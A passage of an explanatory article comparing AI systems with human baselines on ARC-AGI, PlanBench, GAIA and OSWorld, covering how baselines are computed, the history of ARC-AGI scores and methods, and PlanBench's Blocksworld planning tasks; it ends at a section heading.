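# ARC-AGI, PlanBench, OSWorld and GAIA: how AI systems compare with human baselines in reasoning, planning and autonomy

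## What the four benchmarks test and what a human baseline is

ARC-AGI, PlanBench, GAIA and OSWorld are benchmarks for artificial intelligence (AI), each a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Benchmarks have driven much of the field's progress, as Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), because every system faces the same test and anyone can repeat it at little cost. Researchers have also tested people on tasks from all four benchmarks. The human baseline is the result people achieved, which researchers compare with an AI system's score.

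Together, the four benchmarks test reasoning (working out something the task doesn't state), planning (finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal) and autonomy (carrying out many steps without human help). Most of the systems tested are built around a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict which words come next.

### What the test-taker has to do

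ARC-AGI, short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, began as a test of reasoning. Each task in the 2019 version shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker works out the rule and applies it to a new grid, choosing the output grid's size and the colour of every cell. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues kept this format in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) but made the tasks combine several rules at once. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the series, describes the third version as a collection of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, so this version also tests planning and autonomy.

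*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tests language models on planning problems written in plain English. In a typical problem, the model gets a description of some coloured blocks on a table and a list of permitted moves with their conditions (one block at a time, and only if nothing lies on top of it), and must give the moves that lead to a given arrangement. In other tasks, it must check somebody else's plan, predict the situation after a series of moves, or repair a plan after something unexpected has happened.

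*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2024) poses questions of the kind a person might give an assistant. One of the simplest asks how many patients a particular clinical trial enrolled, according to a government website. Harder ones require several steps involving web pages, spreadsheets, images and calculations, but every question has a single short answer. GAIA tests both reasoning with tools and autonomy, since the system must get from the question to the answer without human guidance.

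OSWorld is the most direct test of autonomy among the older three. *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave AI systems a working desktop computer running Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, and requests such as clearing one shop's cookies from the browser. The system carries out each request with mouse and keyboard actions. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, and the correct response to those is to say so.

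Two of the human figures in the table below come from separate studies. *H-ARC* (LeGris and Vong, 2024) tested 1,729 people on the first ARC-AGI. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) asked 50 people for one block-stacking plan each.

| Benchmark | First released | Form of task | Number of tasks | Scoring | Published human figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
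| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Infer a rule from example grids | 1,000 | Output grid must match exactly; three tries | 64.2% on average (public evaluation tasks) |
| PlanBench | 2022 | Write, check or repair a plan under stated rules | About 26,250 prompts | Planning software checks the answer | 78% of people (block-stacking plans only) |
| GAIA | 2023 | Answer a question using the web, files and tools | 466 | Near-exact match with the one right answer | 92% |
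| OSWorld | 2024 | Carry out a request on a real desktop | 369 | A script inspects the final state of the computer | 72.36% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Infer several interacting rules from example grids | 120 in each of two hidden sets | Output grid must match exactly | 66% of attempted test grids; 100% of tasks, each by at least two people |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 2026 | Learn and win a game without instructions | 135 games | Number of actions, relative to a human number | 100% of games, each by at least two of ten people |

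The last column contains different kinds of numbers, which matters a lot when someone says an AI system has reached "human level".

### Easy for people, hard for machines

ARC Prize sums up its design principle as "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI". The other three benchmarks follow a similar principle, though less strictly. Mialon and colleagues wanted GAIA's questions to be conceptually simple for people, even if tedious. The PlanBench team chose planning problems of a type that people generally handle well. Xie and colleagues took many of OSWorld's tasks from forums and tutorials where computer users look for help.

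The alternative, setting harder and harder exams in law, medicine or science, is less informative because difficulty for people turned out to be a poor guide to difficulty for machines. Mialon and colleagues pointed to MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored 86.4%. Experts would get an estimated 89.8% and non-specialists 34.5%. A model that far above the ordinary person in an exam could still fail at errands that the ordinary person finds trivial.

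A score on a medical examination reflects both what the test-taker has learned and how well the test-taker thinks, and a machine can learn an enormous amount. To separate the two, Chollet built tasks only on what he called Core Knowledge: that objects persist, that they can be counted, that a shape can lie inside another. Missing facts therefore cannot explain a system's failure on a task that needs nothing else, and specialist knowledge supplied by its developer cannot explain a success. This reasoning applies in full only to ARC-AGI. GAIA and OSWorld are useful partly because they involve the real web and real software, so a system can fail there because it does not know where a menu is.

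The principle also requires a human baseline, because "easy for people" is a factual claim that could be false. Suppose a machine scores 40% on a new set of puzzles that no person has tried. It may reason badly, or half the puzzles may be ambiguous and a bright adult would get 45%. Nobody can tell these cases apart without testing people on the same puzzles. Benchmark makers do some of this testing before release. Mialon and colleagues had two new annotators answer each question independently, and had to correct or remove about a third of the questions as a result. The ARC Prize Foundation returned a game to its developer if fewer than two of ten people could finish it.

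A human baseline also helps readers interpret a score. A score of 75% on OSWorld, which might otherwise look mediocre, is slightly above the 72.36% that computer science students achieved. Chollet added that a comparison between people and AI systems is fair only if the test assumes no knowledge that people lack and requires no more practice than a person could get.

### Words for systems and for scores

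A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1 is an early example, and *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* treats it as a new kind of model. In a block-stacking problem, such a model can try out moves and discard them before it gives a plan.

An *agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as clicks, searches or moves, towards a goal. In OSWorld, the agent receives a request and a screenshot, takes an action such as right-clicking a certain point on the screen, then receives a new screenshot and chooses its next action. This cycle repeats until the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or runs out of permitted steps.

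A *harness* is the software that supplies a model's instructions, memory and tools during a test. A team at Duke University, for instance, wrote one for ARC-AGI-3 that lets a model run its own Python code to search the record of its earlier moves. A score depends on both the model and the harness, so the ARC Prize Foundation gives every model on its official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard the same five-sentence prompt and no tools.

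*Contamination* is the presence of test tasks, answers or close copies in a model's training data or search results. An assistant that finds a list of GAIA answers while browsing will score well without doing any research. The usual defence is to withhold tasks or answers. For GAIA, Mialon and colleagues released all the questions but withheld the answers to 300. Withholding tasks is harder with commercial models, because they run on their providers' computers and anyone who tests them has to send the tasks there. The ARC Prize Foundation therefore keeps a *semi-private set* of tasks that it does not publish but does show to commercial models through the providers' interfaces.

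A benchmark is *saturated* when top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates systems. If three systems score 98%, 98% and 99%, the difference may come down to a couple of faulty tasks. Systems can overtake people much earlier than this, since a human baseline of 72% leaves 28 points above it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a paper on how regulators use such tests, recommends requiring organisations that cite benchmark results to disclose how saturated the benchmark is and whether anyone has checked it for contamination.

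*Construct validity* is the hardest of these terms to apply. It is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people take it to measure. Chollet gives the example of chess. People have to learn the game, so a person's skill at it is decent evidence of a strong general ability to learn. A chess program may lack that ability, because its programmers did the learning. The same test can therefore be valid for people and invalid for machines. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) raises a related concern about ARC-type puzzles, where most studies report only accuracy and assume that it reflects competence. A system could produce the correct grid using a rule that the puzzle's author never had in mind.

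### Three baselines from the same answers

"The human score" on a test can mean several things, even when everybody agrees on what the test measures. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of AI models in chemistry and biology, requires developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use. It also requires developers to justify any human summary figure that is neither the mean nor the same measure as the model's.

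Ten people each attempt five tasks, and each task takes a number of moves to finish. A machine attempts the same five.

| Task | People who solved it | Median moves among those who solved it | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 8 | Solved in 16 moves |
| 2 | 8 of 10 | 12 | Solved in 24 moves |
| 3 | 6 of 10 | 15 | Solved in 30 moves |
| 4 | 4 of 10 | 20 | Solved in 40 moves |
| 5 | 2 of 10 | 30 | Not solved |

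The *individual average* is the mean success rate of individual people. People succeeded in 30 of 50 attempts, so this baseline is 60%. The machine solved four of the five tasks, or 80%, which is well above this human baseline.

A *panel baseline* counts a task as solvable by humans if at least a set number of people in the group solved it. If that number is two, every task passes, so the baseline is 100% and the machine, at 80%, is below human level. The baseline can be 100% even if nobody solved every task. If the two people who solved task 5 both failed task 4, the best individual result is also four out of five, so the machine matches the best people in the group but still falls below the panel baseline. Requiring three solvers lowers this baseline to 80%, and requiring five lowers it to 60%. With the threshold fixed, adding people to the panel can raise the baseline but not lower it.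 If the benchmark's makers discard every task that misses the threshold, the panel baseline is always 100%.

The third baseline measures efficiency. For each task, it uses the median number of moves among the people who solved it (or, if the number of solvers is even, the higher of the two middle values). The machine needed twice the median number of moves on four tasks, which earns it half marks on each, and it gets nothing for the fifth, so its overall score is 40% of the human standard. People who failed a task are left out of its median, so the standard for task 5 depends on only two of the ten people. Someone who solved four tasks at exactly the median pace and failed the fifth would score 80%, so even a strong member of the group can fall short of the human standard.

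All of these calculations are correct, but a reader who mistakes one kind of number for another can be misled. The individual average shows whether the machine does better than a typical member of the group. A panel baseline helps identify tasks that people can do but the machine still can't. The median among people who succeeded shows whether the machine solves a task as efficiently as they did.

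The published human figures for PlanBench, GAIA and OSWorld are averages of individual scores, as are those of LeGris and Vong for ARC-AGI-1. Chollet's original check on ARC-AGI-1 used a small panel, in which at least one of three people had solved each task. ARC-AGI-2 has both an individual average and a panel result, from the same testing programme. In Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation gave the average person's score as 66% and said that the pooled answers of five to ten people contain the correct answer to every question. ARC-AGI-3 uses a panel to decide which games to include, then scores machines against the median of the people who succeeded, in a measure called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). ARC Prize previously used the second-best person on each level as the standard, and its switch to the median made the target easier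 for machines to reach.

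## 2019 to 2024: ARC-AGI-1 and learning a rule from a few examples

In 2019 François Chollet, then at Google, released the first ARC-AGI tasks with a long argument about what a test of machine intelligence should measure. At the time, AI laboratories were drawing a lot of attention with systems that beat people at board games and video games. Chollet thought these wins showed very little about intelligence, because developers who know a task in advance can give a system as much skill at it as they like.

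They can do this by writing knowledge of the task into the program, as IBM did with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. They can also give the system a great deal of practice. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players, but it could only play a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When it was opened to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. Chollet noted that a strong human player can play an unfamiliar character well on the first try.

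Enough practice can replace understanding altogether. For example, a program could store millions of situations from a game, each with a good move, and handle any new situation by copying the move from the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations it would play very well, but it could not play any other game.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it has not met before. His formal version comes to roughly this, averaged over a range of tasks:

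*value of the skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)*

Generalisation difficulty is high when the simplest rule that fits the practice examples fails on the test. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill at a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million. The first is far more intelligent by this measure, although both now play equally well. Chollet defined the quantities in the formula using the lengths of computer programs, and nobody can calculate them exactly, so the formula is mainly useful as a guide to designing tests.

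On this view, high skill at a single task is weak evidence of intelligence unless one knows how much prior knowledge and training produced it. A fair test must therefore use tasks that are new to both the system and its developers, with only a few examples of each.

Chollet based his tasks on Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology that people are born with a few basic assumptions about the world. According to the theory, people assume that objects hold together, continue to exist when out of sight and affect one another only on contact, and that agents have goals and pursue them efficiently. People also have a sense of small numbers, which they can compare, add and subtract, and of elementary geometry, including distance, direction, and inside and outside. ARC-AGI tasks draw on all of these, with quantities below about ten, and leave out anything people have to learn, including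 words and even arrows. Chollet admitted that psychologists had not settled the list and that his tasks might not capture it well.

Chollet did not consider human intelligence universal. People are very good at finding a short route through a handful of points, but they are worse at finding the longest route than one of the simplest algorithms. His test compares machines with people on the kind of problem that suits people.

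### The grid tasks

An ARC-AGI-1 grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. A task has about three demonstrations on average and usually one test grid. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes a very small task whose inputs are all three-by-three grids with one grey cell in each row.

Suppose that in the first demonstration the grey cells are at the right, middle and left, from the top row down, and the output rows are solid green, yellow and red. In the second, the grey cells are at the left, left and middle, and the output rows are red, red and yellow. In both, the position of the grey cell sets the colour of its whole row: left gives red, middle gives yellow and right gives green. The first demonstration alone would also fit a rule that the top row always turns green, but the second excludes it because its top row turns red. If the test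 input has grey cells at the middle, right and right, the answer is a yellow row above two green ones.

Other rules can fit the same demonstrations. Michael Hodel, a programmer who wrote software to generate new examples of the training tasks, extended this task to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. His version fits every demonstration, though a person would have little reason to think of it.

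A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong, and the score is the share of tasks solved. Chollet allowed three tries at each test grid to allow for slightly ambiguous tasks and mistakes in filling in the cells. After each try, the test-taker learns only whether the answer was right. The later ARC Prize competitions allow two tries, which matters when comparing human and machine scores.

Of the 1,000 tasks, 400 are public training tasks, which are easier and introduce the core knowledge, 400 are public evaluation tasks, and 200 are hidden. By 2024 the hidden tasks were split into two sets of 100, the semi-private set and a fully private set for programs that run on the organisers' machines without internet access (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2024*, 2024). Chollet wrote the tasks by hand because a developer could have worked out the logic of a program that generated them.

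### How well people do

When the first competition took place, the only published human results were from Chollet's check with three people. For *Fast and flexible* (2021), Johnson, Vong and colleagues recruited 95 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and gave each of them ten tasks with three tries at each. On average, people solved 83.8% of their tasks, and each task was solved by at least one person. But the study covered only 40 tasks, all from the easier training set, and excluded any with more than one test grid or an output larger than 15 by 15 cells.

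LeGris and Vong extended the experiment to all 800 public tasks, with 1,729 people recruited in the same way. Most got five randomly chosen tasks, again with three tries at each, so that ten to twelve people attempted each task. Participants solved an average of 76.2% of the training tasks and 64.2% of the evaluation tasks, but 790 of the 800 tasks were solved by at least one person.

The 64.2% average is uncertain because about a quarter of the people working on evaluation tasks dropped out before the end. The average would be 55.9% if they had failed every task they skipped, and 68.9% if they had solved them all. Individual results also varied widely, with a third of people solving every evaluation task they tried and a sixth solving none. Participants received $10 whatever they did, plus a possible $1 bonus, and the researchers describe their averages as what a paid internet worker typically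 achieves at that rate. Better-paid people might well do better.

Other sources give much higher figures. Chollet and colleagues report that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks and together solved all of them. Two people are too few for an average, and nothing suggests that they were typical. The other common figure, 85%, is the score that ARC Prize required for its main prize, although Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* presents it as a baseline set by people who had solved the evaluation set. It happens to be close to the average that Johnson and colleagues found on easy tasks, and it is about 20 points above what LeGris and Vong found on the evaluation tasks.

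| Who took the test | Tasks | Tries | Average success | Solved by at least one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 online workers (Johnson and colleagues) | 40 training tasks | 3 | 83.8% | 100% |
| 783 online workers (LeGris and Vong) | 400 training tasks | 3 | 76.2% | 98.8% |
| 946 online workers (LeGris and Vong) | 400 evaluation tasks | 3 | 64.2% | 98.8% |
| The same 946, counting two tries | 400 evaluation tasks | 2 | 60.2% | 97.8% |
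| Two testers (Chollet and colleagues) | 100 private tasks | not stated | 97% and 98% | 100% |

For comparison with a machine under ARC Prize rules, the 60.2% in the fourth row is the best available individual average.

Estimates of how long people need per task also vary. *ARC-AGI-3* gives about 30 seconds. Participants in the 2021 study took just over three minutes, but they spent only 36 seconds on average before their first action. The 30-second estimate may therefore be closer to the time needed to see the rule than to fill in the grid.

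### From program search to test-time training

The first competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winning entry solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by program search. Its developer had written a library of small functions by hand, with names such as "Move" and "count". For each task, the software tried combinations of these functions to find ones that turned the demonstration inputs into the right outputs, then applied what it found to the test grid. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps. A library of 100 functions allows 10,000 chains of two and 100 million chains of four, so the search soon becomes impractical for rules with many steps.

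The same program solved 57.5% of the 40 training tasks in the study by Johnson and colleagues, nearly three times the share of hidden tasks it solved. Part of that difference must be because the training tasks are easier, and part is probably because the developer could look at them.

Language models did far worse. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, scored 0% when asked directly for the output grid. Four years later, after an enormous increase in scale, GPT-4o solved 5% of the semi-private tasks and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 14%. Chollet and colleagues argued that such models did badly because they related each new situation to patterns in their training data and could not adapt to a task that resembled none of them. Other methods had also improved slowly, and the best score on the private tasks was still only 33% at the start of 2024.

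That June, Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize, which offered $600,000 to the first team to reach 85%. Entries had to finish the 100 private tasks within 12 hours on a single graphics processor, using about $10 of computing. A second leaderboard let people spend up to $10,000 on commercial models. Ryan Greenblatt reached 43% on that leaderboard with a new kind of program search, in which GPT-4o wrote thousands of candidate Python programs for each task and then repaired the most promising failures.

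The best results on the private tasks came from *test-time training*, which temporarily changes a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, for each task. Weights normally stay fixed after training. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) describes one version of the method step by step.

If a task has three demonstrations, the software sets the third aside as a test and uses the first two as its demonstrations. It then does the same with each of the others, which gives it several practice puzzles with known answers. It creates more by rotating and mirroring the grids and swapping the colours, up to 250 examples. The model trains on these briefly, changing only a small set of added weights called an adapter. It then predicts the real output several times, from rotated and mirrored versions of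 the task. The software reverses these changes in the predictions and submits the two most frequent grids. Each new task starts with a fresh adapter.

In an experiment with a small model on 80 tasks, this raised accuracy about sixfold. Without the rotations and other changes, the model solved less than half as many tasks. It solved about a quarter fewer when all tasks shared a single adapter, which suggests that some of the benefit came from adapting to each task's rule and not just from more practice with coloured grids. A larger model scored 53.0% on the public evaluation tasks, and 61.9% when combined with program search. Akyürek and colleagues described the combined result as matching average human performance, and it is just above the 60.2% that people scored with two tries. However, their system scored 47.5% on the semi-private tasks.

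Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman had brought the method to ARC-AGI in 2023. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), a paper by their team, MindsAI, reports that voting over altered versions of a task multiplied private-set accuracy by 2.6, and that test-time training then tripled it. MindsAI had the top score in 2024, 55.5%, but could not win a prize because it did not publish its code. The ARChitects took first place with 53.5%.

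The systems adapted to unfamiliar tasks from a few examples, as Chollet's definition demands, but they also had a great deal of prior training, which makes the achievement less impressive in his terms. Chollet had hoped that his tasks would be hard to mass-produce, but by 2024 researchers had released 400,000 artificial ones, and successful teams relied heavily on such extra training material.

The private tasks also had flaws. Chollet and colleagues re-examined the 2020 entries and found that no single entry had solved more than 20% of these tasks, but together they had solved 49%, all by variants of brute-force search. Nearly half of the set could therefore be solved by a method not generally regarded as intelligent. Over the years, the organisers had also reported around 10,000 scores on the same 100 tasks, and each score revealed a little about the answers.

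### OpenAI's o3

On 20 December 2024, six weeks after the competition closed, OpenAI and ARC Prize announced results for a new reasoning model called o3. ARC Prize had tested it at two settings. At the lower one the model produced six samples per task, and at the higher one 1,024, which took about 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results:

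| Setting | Samples per task | Semi-private tasks | Public evaluation tasks | Cost per semi-private task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 6 | 75.7% | 82.8% | $26 |
| Higher | 1,024 | 87.5% | 91.5% | $4,560 |

The costs are estimates, and ARC Prize has revised them twice as OpenAI's prices became known. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* recorded an original figure of $6,677 for running the 400 public tasks at the lower setting, and the page now gives $66,772. Both figures work out to more per task than the roughly $5 ARC Prize had paid people.

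Chollet, who had spent five years arguing that bigger language models would not solve his benchmark, called the result a breakthrough. He thought o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, which the GPT models could not. OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked, but Chollet guessed that it searched through many possible chains of reasoning, using another model to score them, and so built a new procedure for each task instead of retrieving an old one.

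He did not think that o3 was artificial general intelligence. Even at the higher setting, it failed about 9% of the public tasks, including some that are very easy for people, and he expected it to score below 30% on the forthcoming ARC-AGI-2. He proposed instead that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

o3 seems to have performed better than the average person but worse than a very good one, so whether it had reached human level depends on the human baseline used. It scored 82.8% on the public evaluation tasks, more than 20 points above the average online worker with two tries. Its best score on the hidden tasks was about ten points below the scores of the two testers.

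Part of the dispute was about o3's practice on ARC tasks. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training tasks, or about 300. The rules allowed this, and Chollet had intended those tasks for learning the format. But ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much the training had helped. In a New Scientist report, *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich called the result "a very impressive leap in performance" but was wary of drawing conclusions while outsiders knew so little about how o3 worked.

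Results from the o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 did not settle this. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort on the semi-private tasks, far below the December results. OpenAI said that it had not trained this version directly on ARC-AGI. But it was also a different model, adapted for chat and using much less computing, and any of these changes could have lowered the scores.

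The cost of computing raises a harder problem for Chollet's definition. His formula accounts for a system's prior knowledge and experience but not for computation, which he mentioned only as a possible addition. By that formula, a model that spends $4,560 on one puzzle is no less intelligent than one that spends a few cents. Shortly before o3 appeared, Chollet and colleagues had pointed out that a search method can always score higher with more computing, so a score reflects both the method and its computing budget. They estimated that even Greenblatt's approach would reach 85% if GPT-4o wrote about 100 million programs per task, at a cost of millions of dollars. After o3, ARC Prize began to require cost figures alongside scores.

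Another criticism was that the benchmark partly measures how well a model perceives the grid. A language model typically receives a grid as rows of digits and must work out which cells touch from their positions. Anokas, in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, took a task that OpenAI's o1-mini could solve and doubled every row and column. The rule stayed the same and the puzzle looked no harder to a person, but o1-mini now failed consistently. LeGris and Vong found no relationship between the size of the output grid and human success on the evaluation tasks, which supports the idea that size is a problem only for machines. If this criticism is right, the low scores of earlier models understated how well they could reason, and some of the later rise came from reading large grids more accurately.

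### ARC-AGI-1 in late 2026

These arguments no longer affect who is ahead. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists a verified score of 97.5% for that Anthropic model on the semi-private tasks in July 2026, far above every average measured for people and level with the two testers. The benchmark is now saturated, but language models that answer without a reasoning stage were still doing poorly on it as of March 2026, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. The rise in scores therefore comes largely from reasoning models. Training on public ARC tasks, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) acknowledges for Claude Opus 4.5, also helped to an unknown degree.

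In 2019 Chollet speculated that a machine with human-level results on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations. He added that this might prove completely wrong, as similar hopes for chess had, especially if the tasks allowed some unintelligent shortcut. Beger and colleagues looked for signs of such a shortcut by testing whether models that produce the right grid can use the rule in other ways. For each of the 400 training tasks, a model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five new pairs of grids followed it, invent a pair of its own, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. In the grey-cell task, a model working backwards would be given a yellow row above two green ones and have to put the grey cells in the right places.

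Leading commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the correct output grid for 84% to 89% of the tasks. The five models in the study each passed every additional test on only 21% to 58% of tasks, 25 to 52 percentage points below their ordinary scores. Some of that drop is expected, because a model with an independent 87% chance of passing each of five tests would pass them all only half the time. The researchers also ran most of the models at low reasoning effort to save money. But models often stated a rule correctly and then contradicted it in another test, so the compounding of independent errors doesn't explain the whole drop.

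The models passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time on 50 new tasks that the team made by hand. Team members checked those tasks before the team accepted them, but they only had to produce the output grid, so there is no human baseline for the harder version.

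## 2022 to 2026: PlanBench and whether language models can plan

A PlanBench problem states all its rules, unlike an ARC-AGI puzzle, where a model has to infer the rule and can settle on the wrong one. The test-taker has to find a sequence of moves that obeys the rules and reaches a goal. A program can check any answer, even one that the benchmark's makers never considered.

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University built PlanBench because it doubted the evidence that language models could plan. Much of that evidence came from everyday tasks such as planning a wedding or moving things around a kitchen. Valmeekam and colleagues pointed out that readers tend to give such plans the benefit of the doubt. A model can also produce a plausible plan from general knowledge, without working out whether each step is possible.

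### What makes a plan valid

PlanBench uses *classical planning*, the simplest kind that researchers study. Nothing happens by chance, and the test-taker knows every relevant fact from the start. A *state* is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action *a* has preconditions *pre(a)*, the facts that must be true before anyone can carry it out. It also has effects: the facts it makes true, *add(a)*, and the facts it makes false, *del(a)*. The action is possible in state *s* only if *s* contains all of *pre(a)*, and the new state is then

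*(s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)*

which is the old state without the deleted facts and with the added ones.

A planning problem consists of a set of actions, a starting state and a goal, which is a set of facts that must be true at the end. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is *valid* if each action is possible when its turn comes and the plan achieves the goal. It is *optimal* if no valid plan has a lower total cost. If all actions have the same cost, an optimal plan is a shortest valid plan.

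Blocksworld, the problem set researchers have used most to test language models, has four actions. A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it.

| Action | Must be true | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is clear; X is on the table; hand is empty | Hand holds X | X is clear; X is on the table; hand is empty |
| Put down X | Hand holds X | X is clear; X is on the table; hand is empty | Hand holds X |
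| Stack X on Y | Hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y; X is clear; hand is empty | Hand holds X; Y is clear |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y; X is clear; hand is empty | Hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y; X is clear; hand is empty |

Suppose block C is on block A, while A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. An easy mistake is to place A before B: unstack C from A, put down C, pick up A, stack A on B, pick up B, stack B on C. A checking program applies these actions one by one and updates the list of facts. The first four are possible, but stacking A on B deletes the fact that B is clear. Picking up B requires that fact, so the program rejects the plan at step 5 and reports "B is clear" as the unmet precondition. A plan that stopped after step 4 would also fail, because B would not be on C.

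A valid plan builds the tower from the bottom: unstack C from A, put down C, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B.

Researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation for the actions, starting state and goal. In PDDL, the goal above is `(and (on a b) (on b c))`. PlanBench's software generates problems in PDDL and turns them into English with fixed templates. It then turns the model's answer back into PDDL and passes it to VAL, a checking program that planning competitions also use. Any valid plan counts as correct. In one published example, VAL accepted a six-step plan in which GPT-4 moved a block that wasn't in the way, although four steps were enough.

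### Eight tasks, and the same problems in disguise

Writing a valid plan is only one of PlanBench's eight kinds of task. Valmeekam and colleagues reported these results for GPT-4 in Blocksworld, with worked examples in each prompt:

| Task | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Write a valid plan | 34.3% |
| Write the cheapest valid plan | 33.0% |
| Judge whether a plan works and, if not, name a fault | 58.6% |
| Give the state that results from a series of actions | 31.8% |
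| Make a new plan after an unexpected change | 48.1% |
| Extend the pattern in an example plan to a new problem | 28.2% |
| Reuse the beginning of an example plan | 65.3% |
| Recognise the same goal in a different form | 58% to 87%, depending on the change |

GPT-4 did slightly worse at giving the state that results from a series of moves than at writing a plan, although the first task requires no search, only tracking the blocks as the checking program does. Some of the early difficulty was therefore probably in keeping track of the blocks, not only in choosing good moves. Recognising that a goal is the same as the example's is even easier, since the model only has to repeat the example plan.

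PlanBench also includes Logistics, a set of problems about moving packages by truck within cities and by plane between them. Both sets come in obfuscated versions, which keep the structure of a problem but replace its meaningful names with unrelated words or random strings. Drew McDermott introduced obfuscation to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs didn't depend on any particular subject matter.

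In Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "stack" becomes "overcome" and "unstack" becomes "feast". A clear block has "province", a block on the table has "planet", an empty hand is "harmony", and one block "craves" the block beneath it. The first step of the plan above, unstacking C from A, becomes feasting object C from object A, which is possible only if C craves A, C has province and there is harmony.

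A planning program handles both versions the same way. Valmeekam and colleagues argued that a model reasoning from the stated rules should too, while a model relying on what it has read about blocks and hands should do much worse on the disguised version.

### Fifty people, one problem each

Valmeekam and colleagues recruited 50 people for PlanBench's human baseline through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and gave each person a random problem from the 600 Blocksworld problems in the test set. Participants read the same rules the models were given, briefly saw the solution to an example problem, and then practised on that example. They wrote a plan in their own words and then translated it by choosing each step from a list of actions. The researchers also checked the written plans by hand in case someone had made a mistake in the translation.

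Participants earned $8.12 an hour plus a 50-cent bonus, which doubled if their plan was valid and was lost if it was invalid. The instructions recommended pen and paper.

Of the 50 people, 39 (78%) produced a valid plan. Nobody had asked them for the shortest plan, but 35 of the 39 found it, or 70% of all participants. In another experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether suggestions from a language model helped people plan. Of the 23 people who worked without suggestions, 17 (74%) succeeded.

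The researchers call the 78% a preliminary baseline. With only 50 people tested, the success rate among similar participants could plausibly be from about 65% to 87%. Each person attempted one problem, so a failure could mean either that the person was unable to plan or that they made a single mistake. Most of the problems need eight steps or fewer, so the result is weak evidence of how people would do on long plans.

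The study used only plain Blocksworld, and neither it nor the group's later papers on o1 report testing people on Mystery Blocksworld. People might also do considerably worse on that version, since they would have to remember that "province" means nothing is on top of a block. A low score on the disguised problems shows that a model depends on familiar names, but without human scores, it is unclear whether it depends on them more than people do.

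### Why planning programs became the usual comparison

The group's later papers compare models mainly with *classical planners*, programs that read a problem in PDDL and search for a valid plan. One of these, Fast Downward, solved all 600 Blocksworld problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each, at almost no cost. It can also attempt thousands of new problems, whereas a human baseline would need new participants each time. Some of the problems now in use need plans of more than a thousand steps, which few volunteers would be willing to work through. Because names make no difference to a planner, its result on the plain problems also applies to the disguised ones.

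There is also a practical reason. Someone who needs a reliable plan and can describe the problem in PDDL can run a planner, so a language model needs some advantage over the planner to justify its higher cost.

However, this comparison does not show how models compare with people, because a model can do worse than Fast Downward and still be far better than most people. By Chollet's reasoning, a planner's perfect score is not a sign of general intelligence, because its developers knew exactly what kind of problem it would face.

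### From GPT-3 to o1

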